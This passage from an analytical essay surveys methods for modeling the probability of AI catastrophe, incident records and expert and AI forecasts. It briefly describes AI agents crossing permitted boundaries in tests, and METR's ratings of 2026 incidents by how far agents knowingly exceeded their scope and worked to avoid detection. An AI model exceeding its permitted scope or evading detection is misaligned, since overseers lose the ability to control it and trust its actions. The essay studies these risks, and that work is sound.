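Researchers have started to build models that could take incidents as inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into scenarios and estimates how often each sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm would result. The first two estimates correspond to λ and c. The paper applies its method to cyberattacks that use AI, where analysts can at least observe the early steps.

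*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a failure leads to harm as an organization collects incidents. Its main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system caused heavy losses. The formula requires knowing how common each type of failure is among harmful cases. A bank might learn that from its records, but there are no AI catastrophes to learn it from. The formula also assumes that, among harmful cases, the type of failure is unrelated to the level of automation. This seems doubtful, because a highly automated system fails in ways that a closely supervised one cannot.

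*Dark Speculation* (2025) handles missing data differently, by combining written scenarios of AI disasters with a statistical model of how large the losses might be. All three papers came out before the July incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, discusses the fault trees and event trees that reactor analysts use. It notes that for AI catastrophes, experts dispute both the shape of the tree and the numbers on its branches, and that existing work mostly handles this uncertainty with narrative instead of explicit probabilities.

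Anthropic's *Risk Report* fits that description. It sets out a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and labels many of them "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" in its headings. Readers can see which claim a new incident would weaken, but they cannot multiply these labels to get an overall probability. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not independently check the data behind each claim.

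Combining incidents with laboratory tests is hard. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that tests usually report how often agents misbehave within a fixed number of steps, which does not reveal the risk at each step. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of crossing a boundary at every step of an impossible task. One has a 10% chance of giving up at each step, so it crosses the boundary about 9% of the time before it stops. The other has only a 1% chance of giving up at each step, so it crosses half the time because it keeps trying for longer. An incident report that describes one run also doesn't reveal whether the agent crossed because its risk at each step was high or because it was persistent.

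METR has begun to record incidents in a way that makes them easier to compare. In its June progress report, METR (2026) rated them separately on how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope and how much it did to avoid detection. Those ratings could help sort incidents by the barriers they got past. But none of this work has yet turned the 2026 incidents into a probability of catastrophe, so AI has no equivalent of the reactor studies' precursor sums.

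### Did forecasters change their minds?

The available forecasts come mostly from judgment. People in the field often share their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine this probability.

The most systematic human forecasts date from just before the Hugging Face attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and skilled forecasters between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading AI models a similar question on September 10. The table shows the median answers.

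| AI-caused catastrophe | Experts, May–June | AI models, September |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The forecasters in the right-hand column are different, so the comparison can't show that the July incidents changed anyone's mind. The AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5%, which is below the experts' figure, to 7.5%.

Both groups tied the danger mainly to future capabilities. The median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The AI models put the risk at only 0.01% within 12 months but 0.47% by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months, some 14 times as high. Assuming faster progress over the next six months raised each model's estimate for 2030 by a factor of about 1.4, not far from the factor of 1.7 for an incident in the invented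 chain above.

Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Some forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any event killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, an incident can be evidence that today's barriers are weaker than previously estimated and also lower the risk of a later catastrophe, depending on how governments respond.

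Some people have become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Public statements like this are a biased sample, though, because people whose views have not changed seldom announce it. Other changes in opinion came from evidence about AI capabilities rather than incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a METR report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

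There is therefore little evidence that the 2026 incidents changed forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute could easily gather more by asking the same experts its May questions again, and asking anyone whose forecast had changed which events led to the change.
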